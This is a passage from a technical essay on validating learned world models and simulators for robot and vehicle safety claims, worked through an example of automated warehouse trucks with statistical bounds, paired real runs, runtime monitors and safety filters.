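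To choose trials by predicted error, engineers need an error score that works where they have little data, which is where a model's own uncertainty is least reliable. *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding two models. One learns from ordinary video, without records of actions, and proposes plausible future scenes. The other uses a few relevant features to infer which action would lead to each scene. The world model then predicts the result of that action, and if its prediction differs greatly from the proposed scene, the action is worth trying for real.

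Across nine simulated tasks, this method roughly doubled the value of each new sample and improved the resulting policies by about 22%. In small grid worlds, it did about as well as a method that chose samples using the true errors. It works because video of a scene is often much easier to find than records of the actions behind it. The warehouse company might find plenty of security footage of trucks cornering, but if no camera has recorded a fast truck on a wet ramp, the method can propose little for that case. According to the paper, a model trained on runs of a few chosen policies can also get much worse outside them, which is acceptable if the model is used for one frozen policy but not if it will also be used for next month's policy.

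### Collecting the data safely

At a 5% tipping rate, trucks would tip about 100 times in 2,000 fast corners. Many methods for choosing samples don't account for such accidents. *What Are the Odds?*, a 2024 paper on statistical model checking, distinguishes methods that may sample any state, including unsafe ones, from those that must avoid unsafe states while they learn. Badings and colleagues' method belongs to the first group. To use such a method, the warehouse engineers need to make their trials safe enough, and each way of doing so changes what they can learn from the data.

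They can use a closed floor and outriggers, as in the search for exploits. But outriggers add weight, usually low down, which may make the truck harder to tip than the one the company will deploy.

The engineers can also raise the speed in small steps, predicting the outcome before each one and continuing only if the previous prediction was right. Or they can test a smaller truck. A rigid truck starts to tip when v²/R exceeds g₀b/h, where v is its speed, R the corner's radius, g₀ the acceleration of gravity, b half the truck's width and h the height of its centre of mass. A quarter-scale truck on a quarter-scale corner should therefore tip at half the speed. The formula doesn't cover tyres, suspension or water on the floor, which don't shrink in the same way.

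A safety driver can take over when a run looks dangerous, but then nobody sees how it would have ended. If the driver intervenes in 40 of the 500 ramp trials, the missing outcomes can raise the error limit there by up to 0.08, roughly doubling it. Leaving those 40 runs out would remove the cases that matter most. Ross and Bagnell stopped their helicopter's training runs when it strayed too far from hovering. They were able to test the finished policies without this cut-off because the helicopter was simulated.

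Software can also intervene through a shield, a program that blocks actions that might violate the specification. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a shield from sampled transitions by assuming the worst case statistically consistent with them. These shields kept the simulated agents within the specification, while shields built from the best estimates did not. The robust shields were also very cautious when there were few samples. A shield like this has no basis for allowing a fast run on a ramp with no records, so it can't produce the first data there.

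Finally, the engineers can depart from the old policy a little at a time. A truck might drive as the human drivers do up to a corner, take that corner fast, and then slow down. This yields real records of fast corners while keeping the rest of the run familiar. But it never reaches states that arise only after two fast corners in a row, such as those involving a load that the first corner loosened. Delgrange and colleagues' limit on policy changes has a similar drawback, since fast corners would become common only after hundreds of small updates.

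Simpler limits can work well for robots, since a robot arm that drops a toy carrot can pick it up again. Yin and colleagues restricted how far each joint could move and had the robot retrieve objects that drifted towards the edge of its reach, which let it collect data for up to eight hours without supervision.

### States that nobody can sample

No trial can include a loaded truck hitting a person or driving off the edge of a loading dock. Trial data will never bound the model's error in these states, so the engineers have to rely on assumptions instead.

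The safest substitute is to count an event that comes before the dangerous outcome as harm. For example, a truck lifts a wheel before it tips over. If the specification forbids lifting a wheel, the engineers can measure how often that happens without needing to know what follows. This assumes that every tip begins with a lift that the sensors can detect. It also makes the specification stricter, because it forbids lifts after which the truck would have come down safely.

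Physical laws can also make up for missing data. With b = 0.5 metres and h = 1.25 metres, the formula gives a tipping speed of 2.8 metres per second on a corner with a radius of two metres. If a sliding load moves the combined centre of mass of truck and load 10 centimetres outwards, the tipping speed drops to 2.5. The engineers can use the formula if they have firm limits on the load's weight and on how far it can slide, and they can measure the sliding on a tilting platform. Fitting a curve to slower trials would be much riskier, because trials at 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 metres per second might produce no tips, and the curve would then predict very few at 2.8.

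Engineers can use a crash dummy in place of a person if they assume that people move as the dummy does, but real people may jump aside or freeze. Accident records from other warehouses show how collisions unfold, as the dashcam videos did for the driving models in Wisconsin. These records contain no ordinary runs, so they can't show how often accidents happen. The other warehouses' trucks and floors also have to be similar enough to those in this warehouse.

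A detailed simulator can produce any number of catastrophes, but using them assumes that it simulates them accurately. Jang and colleagues checked their simulated paper mill against held-out production records, comparing the spread of the measurements, their patterns over time and the response to sudden changes. This is good evidence that the simulator is accurate for ordinary production, but such records contain few disasters. For the warehouse, the engineers would have to check each part of the simulator separately, for example tyre grip on a test bench and braking on an empty floor. They would then have to assume that the parts still behave the same way when they act together in a crash.

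If no substitute is convincing, the error limit for that region stays at 1 and the policy has to avoid it. This is hard to prove. Even if simulated trucks go over the dock edge in only one run in 10,000, real trucks may do so much more often, because errors elsewhere in the run could send them there, and those errors still add up to 0.08 after the 2,500 trials. Reducing that sum to 0.001 over five manoeuvres would require an error limit of about 0.0002 in every region, which takes around 70 million records for each. A steel barrier along the dock edge would be cheaper, and the engineers can test its strength without driving a truck off the dock.

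## Testing the verdict with a few real runs

So far, the engineers have tested manoeuvres one at a time and added up the possible errors. The total depends on several assumptions, for example that the recorded state includes everything that affects the next manoeuvre. They can test these assumptions together by running the finished policy from beginning to end.

Suppose the company has capped the truck's speed, so the policy stays off the wet ramp and takes fast corners on only 3% of its manoeuvres. A run is five manoeuvres, and it succeeds if the truck holds its line throughout. In the refitted model, 90% of runs succeed. Given the error limits from the 2,500 trials, that figure is off by at most 3 percentage points, so at least 87% of real runs should succeed. The company can make 50 real runs on a closed floor, with a safety driver whose interventions count as failures.

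### Correcting the simulated average

If 35 of the 50 real runs succeed, the estimated success rate is 70%, give or take 13 points at 95% confidence. The engineers can narrow this margin by using the model to simulate each run from the same bay, with the same load and floor condition, and comparing the simulated outcome with the real one.

Let Y be the real outcome of a run, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let F be the model's outcome from the same start. Then

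E[Y] = E[F] + E[Y − F].

This holds however bad the model is, because the two F terms cancel. Simulated runs are cheap, so the engineers can estimate the first average almost exactly. They need real runs only for the second, which is the model's average error. With N simulated runs and n further runs done both ways, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ Fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Fᵢ).

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. For example, they have used it to classify galaxies, where a computer labels many images and people label a few. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robots.

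Suppose 90% of 1,000 simulated warehouse runs succeed. In the 50 paired runs, the model predicts 44 successes and the real truck achieves 35, all of them among those 44. The difference Y − F is −1 in nine pairs and 0 in the other 41, so it averages −0.18. The estimated real success rate is 90% − 18% = 72%.

Its variance is the sum of two parts:

Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n = 0.09/1,000 + 0.148/50 ≈ 0.0030.

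The square root is 0.055, which gives a margin of 11 points. For the real runs alone, the variance is 0.21/50, or 0.0042, and the margin is 13 points. Without the model, the engineers would need about 69 real runs to get the 11-point margin, so the simulations save them about 19 real runs.

The estimate also contradicts the verdict, because the top of its interval is 83% and the error limits implied at least 87%. One of the assumptions is probably wrong, and the nine pairs that disagree are the place to look for the mistake. Perhaps the first corner loosens the load and the truck then drifts on the second, which trials of single corners couldn't reveal. Even an interval that included 87% would have supported the verdict only weakly, because 50 runs are too few to distinguish 87% from 80%.

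### When the simulated runs help

Increasing the number of simulated runs from 1,000 to a million would still leave the margin at about 11 points, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 50 differences.

The simulated runs help only if Y − F varies less than Y does, so the model has to predict which runs will fail, not just how many. Suppose the model again predicts 44 successes and the truck again achieves 35, but only 31 runs are successes in both, which is about what chance would produce. The estimate is still 72%, but the margin grows to 15 points, wider than the engineers would get from the real runs alone.

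They can reduce this risk by simulating each start many times and using the average as F. This removes the model's randomness from the comparison, but the real truck's randomness remains. If every start has the same 70% chance of success, even a perfect model can't narrow the interval.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They matched a physics simulator to the arm by hand. For each real starting position, they averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on the other objects. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested both on the real arm and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the 90% confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.160. This reduced the number of real trials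 needed by more than 25%. For a general-purpose policy called π₀, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was more than 20%.

When they restricted π₀ to three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations didn't help, even though the simulator, robot and policy were the same. The engineers therefore can't assume a model that helped with one test will help with the next, and they should measure the correlation on some pairs before running a large simulation.

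The guarantee also requires the paired runs and the extra simulated runs to come from the same mix of conditions. Badithela and colleagues couldn't fully meet it, because their extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones. The warehouse engineers can meet it more easily by drawing 1,050 starts at random from the planned schedule, simulating them all, and running a random 50 on the real truck. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a few paired real runs to correct simulated estimates.

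The corrected estimate applies only to that mix of conditions. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the best policy grasped the correct part of an object in 80% of ordinary runs, but in only 15% of runs with severe lighting changes. Fifty truck runs in daylight therefore provide little evidence of how the policy will perform on the night shift.

### Why a few runs can't rule out a rare disaster

If each run ends in disaster with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n. After fifty clean runs, the upper limit on the disaster rate is therefore about 6%. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the engineers need about 3,000 clean runs.

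A good policy can easily fail this test. If its true disaster rate is one in 10,000, it has a 26% chance of at least one disaster in 3,000 runs. With one disaster, the upper limit on the rate is about one in 630. To allow for one disaster and still show a rate below one in a thousand, the engineers would have to plan for about 4,700 runs from the start.

The paired simulations don't help here. Suppose the real rate is one in 200 but the model predicts one in 10,000. There is a 78% chance that all 50 real runs are clean, and their simulated partners almost certainly will be too. Every difference is then zero, and so is the correction. The variance formula gives a tiny margin around one in 10,000, and the engineers would report a risk 50 times too low.

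Badithela and colleagues avoid this false precision by using intervals that are valid for any number of runs, but these intervals have to stay wide. Fifty clean pairs show only that less than 6% of runs that are clean in the model end in disaster in reality, and the real runs alone give the same limit.

For rare disasters, the engineers still depend on the error limits for each region and on substitutes, such as counting a lifted wheel as harm. They can at least check the substitutes with a few real runs. If the model predicts a wheel lift in 5% of runs and the engineers see lifts in 12 of 50, the model underestimates wheel lifts, which come before tipping. They would still need physics or other data to determine how often a lift turns into a tip.

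### Learned simulators as judges of robot policies

A hand-built simulator takes a lot of work, so robotics researchers have started to use learned video models to judge policies. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google DeepMind's video generator Veo on robot data and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. The policy chose actions based on the generated images, and the model generated the next images from those actions. People then judged whether each eight-second video showed a success.

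In ordinary scenes, the model ranked eight versions of the policy accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. Other tests added a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and matching scenes were built for the real robot. For the best policy, predicted and real success across these changes correlated at 0.86. The model correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would reduce success the most.

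It also revealed dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. The real robot behaved in the same unsafe way when the researchers recreated the scene with props. This gives the warehouse an easy way to find dangers worth testing, although it doesn't show how often they occur.

The video models that Yin and colleagues trained on human data often showed missed grasps as successes. Two projects from 2026 try to prevent this error in video models by altering recorded actions to produce misses and other mistakes, then rewarding the model for generating plausible results.

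In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their model against RoboTwin, a physics simulator. Four policies made 240 attempts at three tasks. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their model, HF-WM, against real robots. Six policies each took part in the same 90 sessions, and GPT-5 judged the generated videos. The table includes Ctrl-World, an earlier model that Li and colleagues used for comparison.

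| World model | Reference | Correlation of success rates | Average size of the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ctrl-World | RoboTwin | 0.860 | 12.9 points |
| DreamTrue | RoboTwin | 0.964 | 7.1 points |
| HF-WM | real robots | 0.983 | 2.4 points |

DreamTrue overestimated success by 0.4 percentage points on average, compared with 5.4 for Ctrl-World. Its bias was small because its mistakes nearly cancelled out. The generated video showed a success in 12 of the 144 failed attempts and a failure in 11 of the 96 successful ones. For a safety case, the first kind of mistake matters far more, and it hid one in every 12 failures.

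The high correlations also come from an easier task than the warehouse's. Both models received actions the policy had already taken in the reference environment, so the policy never had to react to generated images. If a generated image puts a shelf 20 centimetres too far away, a policy reacting to that image would steer towards the shelf, and the next image would start from a worse position. Replaying recorded actions avoids this build-up of errors. The actions can also reveal the outcome, because a robot that has dropped something may reach down again. The company also has no recorded actions to replay before the truck has driven.

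HF-WM's correlation is also uncertain because it comes from only six policies. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.84 to nearly 1.

*GigaWorld-1* tested world models with the policy reacting to generated images, and found that the baseline models from a public competition often overestimated success. Choromanski and colleagues' model underestimated it. There is no standard correction, so the engineers need to pair real runs of their own policy with runs in their own model. These pairs also correct for the judge's mistakes, because F is the outcome that the model and the judge produce together.

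Such a check is needed even when the generated video looks smooth and stable, because a video in which nothing moves also has a stable background. In the same project's data, a score for background stability had a correlation of −0.45 with people's ratings of how well the generated runs matched the real ones.

### Failures in the wrong places

A world model can predict a policy's success rate accurately and still be wrong about how the policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with RoboTwin on 20 tasks. Five policies each made 50 attempts at every task, and in the world models they reacted to the generated images. Experts labelled each failure as a planning error, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping the right one. They also recorded the stage at which it happened.

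For comparison, the researchers repeated the attempts in RoboTwin itself, to see how much the results change by chance.

| Evaluator | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failure stages | Average error in the frequency of each failure type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboTwin, repeated | 0.942 | 0.903 | 6.1 points |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 | 15.9 points |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 | 18.4 points |
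| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 | 17.1 points |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 | 21.1 points |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 | 23.6 points |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 | 33.5 points |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 | 22.4 points |

DW05 was the best at predicting which policies succeed more often, but it was almost useless for predicting where they fail. When arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of attempts and while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would have tried to improve the placing rather than the grasping.

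Zhang and colleagues also looked for failure boundaries, where a small change in the scene makes a policy much less reliable. They selected 60 pairs of nearby conditions whose success rates in RoboTwin differed by at least 30 points, then measured those rates again with fresh runs so that chance wouldn't exaggerate the differences. The seven models made 420 predictions for these pairs, and 400 of them, or 95.2%, understated the change.

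In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to zero. Of seven models, four predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

This is a serious fault when setting a safe speed limit. Suppose the truck holds its line in 98% of corners at 2.0 metres per second and 50% at 2.4. A model that predicts 95% and 85% would make the higher speed look only modestly riskier. The engineers should therefore add paired runs on both sides of any suspected boundary and record where and how each run fails. They should keep these runs out of the overall average, because they chose the conditions to be difficult.

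### Why a high correlation can hide this

Like a ranking, a correlation ignores the scale of the predictions. If three policies really succeed 95%, 75% and 55% of the time and a model predicts 97%, 87% and 77%, the correlation is 1, but the model predicts a 23% failure rate for the worst policy when the true rate is 45%.

Success rates also average over conditions, so opposite errors can cancel, as in the example of left and right turns. Suppose a truck policy fails on 60% of runs on a wet floor and never on a dry one, and the floor is wet for 10% of runs. A model that predicts a 6% failure rate on both floors gets the overall rate right, and if it gets the overall rate right for every policy, its predictions correlate perfectly with the real rates. But if the floor is wet for half the runs in a rainy month, the real failure rate rises to 30% while the model still predicts 6%.

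A third reason is what researchers choose to compare. Li and colleagues calculated one correlation over 24 combinations of task, policy and visual setting. If some tasks are much harder than others, a model can get a high correlation just by predicting worse results on those tasks, even if its predictions don't distinguish between the policies. Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation across policies within each task and then averaged the results, which removes this advantage.

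Ctrl-World's correlation was 0.860 in the test with combined tasks and replayed actions, but 0.173 in the test with separate tasks and policies that reacted to its images. The tests also used different tasks and policies, and the model was trained differently, so these two features may not explain the whole gap. Still, a verifier can conclude little from a correlation without knowing how the researchers obtained it.

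### Testing a policy that was optimised in the model

The policies in these four comparisons were developed outside the world models. For example, Choromanski and colleagues tested policies that had learned from human demonstrations, and Tu and colleagues took theirs from a public leaderboard. Nobody had selected the policies for doing well in the world model used to evaluate them, so there was no particular reason to expect them to exploit its errors.

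Optimising a policy in the model tends to select for errors that raise its predicted success, as the search for exploits showed. The model's errors on earlier policies are therefore a poor guide to its error on the new one. Suppose the warehouse model's predicted success rates were within three percentage points of the truth for 20 older policies. If the engineers then search through thousands of new policies and the best has a predicted success rate of 99%, they have no good reason to expect at least 96% in reality.

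Prediction-powered inference still works for such a policy, because the engineers run that policy for real and the formula doesn't require an accurate model. But the simulations may no longer reduce the number of real runs needed. Suppose the model predicts success in all 1,000 simulated runs and all 50 paired ones, but the real truck succeeds in only 35 of those 50. The correction is −30 points, so the estimate is 70%, give or take 13 points. The 50 real runs alone would give the same result, because the model predicts success whether the truck succeeds or fails.

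The engineers also have to freeze the policy before the test. If they change it after seeing the results, the new version needs 50 new runs. Repeating this until a version passes would bring back the optimiser's curse, even though the runs use real trucks.

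## Stating a limited verdict and watching for its limits

Suppose the truck held its line in 44 of the 50 real runs, as the model predicted, so nothing contradicts the error limits. The engineers' evidence covers only certain floors, loads and speeds, and only runs of five manoeuvres. In their verdict, they therefore have to state the risk inside this validated region, how often a truck leaves it, and what happens when it does.

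### Writing the claim

If harm means tipping over, the probability of harm in one run is at most

P(tips before leaving the region) + P(leaves the region) × q,

where q is an upper limit on the chance of tipping after leaving, wherever the truck leaves. Suppose the region consists of dry floors, loads up to 800 kilograms and speeds below the cap. The route plan keeps fast, loaded corners to 3% of manoeuvres, so this share doesn't depend on the model. If a truck leaves the region, it brakes to a stop, and the engineers have tested such stops on a wet floor.

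| Quantity | Evidence | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tipping on a fast, loaded corner | 105 tips in 2,100 records | 6.3% per corner |
| Tipping in slow driving | no tips in 99,900 records | 0.005% per manoeuvre |
| Leaving the region | 1% of simulated runs, plus 3.5 points for the model's error inside the region | 4.5% per run |
| Tipping after leaving | no tips in 300 emergency stops | 1.6% per stop |

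The table uses five statistical limits, because the 3.5 points combine one error limit for slow driving with another for fast corners. Each limit holds with 99% confidence, so all five hold together with at least 95% confidence. Over five manoeuvres, the risk of tipping inside the region is at most about 0.97%, and leaving adds 4.5% × 1.6%, or 0.07%. The claim could read:

> With 95% confidence, a truck running version 14 of the policy tips over in at most 1.1% of runs. A run is five manoeuvres starting from a loading bay, on a dry floor, with a load of at most 800 kilograms and fast, loaded corners on at most 3% of manoeuvres. The truck leaves these conditions in at most 4.5% of runs. It then brakes to a stop, and tips over in at most 1.6% of those stops.

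Without the tests of emergency stops, q would be 1 and the total would be about 5.5%. Even 1.1% is too high, since at 200 runs a day it could mean two tipped trucks a day. If the company gave up fast corners, the limit would fall to about 0.09%. Most of that would come from leaving the region, so more stopping trials would then be worth paying for.

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, a set of principles from July 2026, similarly ties validation to the model's intended use. The principles include questions about where the model stops being reliable, what the system does at that point, and who can stop deployment if the evidence proves inadequate. They also call for a time-stamped record of what the system perceived, inferred and did, along with the model and simulator versions. The warehouse company needs such a record to find out whether its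 trucks are still inside the region.

### Counting the exits

To find the 1% in the table, the engineers stop each simulated run at its first step outside the region, much as *MOReL* ends a run at an unknown pair. They then add the model's measured errors inside the region. If the runs continued, the result would depend on untested predictions.

Suppose there is a narrow aisle beside the loading dock, and the company has no records of trucks driving in it. In the model, 2% of runs enter the aisle and one in 10,000 goes over the dock edge. The engineers can't report one in 10,000 as the risk of going over the edge, because that figure depends on the model's predictions of how trucks move in the aisle, so they have to start from the 2% of runs that enter it.

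This calculation covers only exits that the truck's own driving causes under the conditions of the trials. A leaking roof could also put a truck on a wet floor, and if the trials had no leaks, the error limits don't account for them. The company would need maintenance records to estimate how often the roof leaks.

Once trucks are in use, the engineers can count real exits. If trucks leave the region in 100 of the first 1,000 runs, the 4.5% limit is wrong and the company should withdraw the claim, even if no truck has tipped.

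### The admissibility ladder

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels for video world models. A model must meet each level's requirements before moving to the next, and its verdicts count as safety evidence only at the top level.

| Level | What developers can claim | Evidence they need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0: generation quality | The video looks plausible. | Scores for visual quality and smoothness over time |
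| L1: action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos. | Tests of whether the video follows the commanded action |
| L2: envelope-declared | Verdicts are valid within declared conditions and up to a declared horizon. | Checks against real behaviour, a limit on drift, and a detector that rejects unfamiliar inputs |
| L3: failure-attributable | Developers can tell a failure of the simulator from a failure of the policy. | Known signs of failure outside the declared conditions, and a procedure for assigning the cause |
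| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Success in the model predicts success in reality, within the declared conditions. | A measured correlation between simulated and real results |

They tried the lower levels on two driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They used 400 clips of real driving and commanded one of eight manoeuvres in each, such as a left curve or a stop. A separate network then inferred the car's manoeuvre and path from the generated video.

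| Measure | Vista | Epona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fréchet Video Distance, a standard score of visual quality (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Share of clips that follow the commanded manoeuvre | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Horizon within which the average distance stays below 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video looks slightly better, but Epona follows commands more often and for twice as long. Someone who chose a simulator by visual quality would have picked the worse one for testing a policy. Two models are too few to show how often this happens. The comparison is also uneven, because the Vista clips came from an earlier benchmark, while the researchers generated the Epona clips through their own adapter.

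Both models pass L1, which only requires them to follow commands more often than chance, which is one time in eight. Vista passes even though it gets two in three manoeuvres wrong. Both horizons are also too short to cover a full emergency stop from 30 metres per second, which takes about four seconds.

Most of L2 remains untested. Oefinger and colleagues measured the horizon against the commanded path, not real physics, and they didn't test any detector for unfamiliar inputs. They didn't test L3 or L4, because those levels need real failure data and real runs. They also leave open whether the five levels are in the right order and are enough together.

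L4 looks too weak for a safety claim like the one about the truck, because a high correlation doesn't limit the size of the error. Developers who use the ladder for safety limits should also require a maximum error.

### Checking the model while the truck drives

A runtime monitor compares predictions with events as they happen. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses monitors to choose among several models when the designers may not know which is right. Each model consists of equations of motion, a control program, and a computer-checked proof that the program is safe if the equations are true.

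A theorem prover turns each model into two tests. A controller monitor checks whether the proved program could take a proposed action. A model monitor checks whether the equations allow the change the sensors have just recorded. At every step, the system may take only actions that pass the controller monitors of all the remaining models. It then discards every model that the observed result contradicts.

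Suppose the engineers have three models of the warehouse floor, in which a truck can brake at 1, 2 or 3 metres per second squared. From two metres per second, it would need 2, 1 or 0.67 metres to stop. The truck begins by keeping two metres clear, which is safe under all three models. When it brakes fully and slows at 2 metres per second squared, the system discards the other two models, and the truck then needs only one metre clear.

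Fulton and Platzer prove that such a system never reaches an unsafe state if one model in the set is accurate and some action always passes all the remaining monitors. They tested their method in 1,000 simulated episodes of cruise control in which an unknown factor distorted the car's acceleration. It had no crashes, compared with 204 for an earlier method, and earned more reward.

The guarantee depends on the accurate model being in the set and staying accurate. If the truck discards the weak-braking model on a dry floor and then reaches a wet patch, it will follow too closely. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models whenever their simulated car begins a new part of its task, and the truck could do the same whenever it enters a new area. The engineers also need a rule for when observations contradict every model and leave the set empty. The basic algorithm would then allow the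 truck to take any action, so an empty set should trigger the emergency stop instead.

A learned world model is harder to contradict because it usually gives some probability to almost every outcome. If the model gives a 1% chance to a drift of more than 20 centimetres on a corner, one such drift proves little. Five in 100 corners would be strong evidence against the model, since five or more would happen only about 0.3% of the time if it were accurate. But by then the truck would have taken 100 corners with a bad model.

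### A filter that acts before the edge

A monitor that raises the alarm at the edge of the region may leave the truck no time to stop. The safety filter that Seo and colleagues built for their simulated car looks ahead instead. It gives every state a margin ℓ, which is negative if the state is a failure, and calculates a value V. Leaving out a discount factor, the rule is

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) },

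where s′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. V is the smallest margin on the best path still available. If it is negative, the model predicts that failure is unavoidable even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

The filter also treats unfamiliar territory as failure. It replaces ℓ(s) with

min{ ℓ(s), κ(ε − u) },

where u measures how much an ensemble of models disagrees about the step into that state, ε is a threshold set by conformal prediction, and κ is a positive constant. Too much disagreement makes the margin negative. The robot carries out its own policy's action as long as the value of the predicted next state stays above a small limit. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the action with the highest V.

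Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. They ran each version from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar steps | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
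| The same, with an uncertainty score that includes ordinary randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The filter halved the failure rate but replaced more than a third of the robot's actions. The cruder uncertainty score reduced failures slightly further, mostly by keeping the robot from finishing. Seo and colleagues also used the filter on a physical arm playing Jenga, with a world model trained on 720 runs. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, it fell less often with the new filter than with the older one, which guarded only against known failures.

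A failure rate of 20% is far too high for a safety case, and the block test was favourable because the training data included 3,000 runs of the same policy that the filter later supervised. The warehouse has no such data. Seo and colleagues state that they can't guarantee zero failures. Their filter assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unknown disturbs it. The model can also be wrong about familiar steps.

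### Fallbacks and late alarms

The filter's fallback actions come from the same world model that may be failing, so the engineers should prefer a simple fallback that they can test without the model, such as braking to a stop. Stopping isn't always safe either. Hard braking can tip a high load, and a truck that stops in a doorway can block an escape route. A drone can't stop in mid-air without power, and doctors can't switch off a heart pump just because a model becomes unreliable. Each system needs its own fallback, tested from the states in which it will have to work.

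The alarm also has to come early enough. Suppose a truck enters a wet patch at 3 metres per second and can decelerate at only 1 metre per second squared on water. Its monitor takes 0.3 seconds to collect the three unusual readings needed to raise the alarm. The truck travels 0.9 metres in that time and another 4.5 metres while braking, for a total of 5.4 metres. If something solid stands 3 metres into the patch, the truck will hit it even if the monitor starts reacting at the first skid. The engineers can set the alarm to go off at least a stopping distance before the edge of the patch, but this requires a sensor that can detect water from that distance, and the buffer reduces the area where the truck can work.

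Some exits give no warning. A pallet may break without an earlier sign, and a camera may not distinguish clean water from polished concrete. Damage can also build up where no sensor detects it, for example if trucks repeatedly knock a rack until its bolts loosen.

The claim has to include exits that the monitor misses. If the monitor misses one exit in ten and the engineers assume that every missed exit ends in a tip, q rises from 1.6% to about 11%, and the total rises from 1.1% to about 1.5%. They can estimate the miss rate by wetting the floor on purpose and counting how often the alarm fails to sound in time. They can't get the miss rate from a conformal threshold, which limits only false alarms.

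### When deployment changes the world

All the calculations so far assume that the real dynamics P stay the same when the policy changes. This is reasonable for friction, but people respond to how trucks drive. Staff who know that automated trucks always stop for them may start stepping out without looking.

*Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) makes this argument about economics. Forecasting models of the time contained a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which suggested that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Lucas gives a model in which suppliers produce more when prices rise unexpectedly, because they mistake part of a general price rise for stronger demand for their own goods. Past data then show higher output when inflation is higher. If the government makes high inflation permanent, suppliers come to expect it and the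 extra output disappears.

Lucas's critique applies even to a model that describes the old economy perfectly. Such a model could still predict the new policy's effects wrongly, because people's rules for making decisions change with the policy. More data from before the change can't solve this problem. Lucas concludes that accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can simulate a new policy.

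For the warehouse, the dynamics become P_π, which depends on the policy in use. The model's error after deployment is at most

e(s,a) + d(s,a),

where e is the error that the engineers measured before deployment and d is the total variation distance between the old and new dynamics. If d averages 0.01 per manoeuvre, the limit on leaving the region rises from 4.5% to 9.5% over five manoeuvres. Trials on a closed floor reveal nothing about d, because there are no staff there to adapt.

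Lucas proposes modelling how people's behaviour depends on the policy. He expects this to work best when the policy follows an announced rule that people understand, because their response is then easier to predict. The company could explain to staff when its trucks will and won't stop, then observe how they behave around a slow, well-guarded truck.

Machine learning researchers study a similar effect called performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a customer may default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Developers often respond by refitting the model to the new data, but deploying the refitted model shifts the data again, and the cycle repeats (*Dissecting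 Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey).

Suppose the rate at which people step out at corners is 4% plus half the rate the model predicts, because a truck that expects people slows down and people step out in front of slow trucks. A first model predicts 4%, and using it makes the true rate 6%. The engineers refit the model to predict 6%, and the true rate becomes 7%. Further refits bring both rates to 8%, where they stay. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. If the added part were 1.2 times the prediction instead of half, the first model would produce a true rate of 8.8%, the second would produce 14.6%, and the rate would keep rising with each refit.

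Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data change little enough when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, refitting may never converge. Convergence doesn't imply safety. At 8%, the warehouse model is accurate again, but people now step out twice as often as the first model predicted.

Evidence from roads suggests that human drivers adapt to automated cars, but researchers disagree about how. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which people followed automated cars more closely than ordinary ones. A Dutch field experiment found that some drivers might exploit automated cars by merging abruptly in front of them. Other researchers attribute such differences to drivers' trust in the technology, or to biases in data that the automated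 cars collected. Rahmani and colleagues also analyzed recordings from Waymo and Lyft cars, and found that automated cars kept larger safety margins but that their caution could surprise human drivers and create danger.

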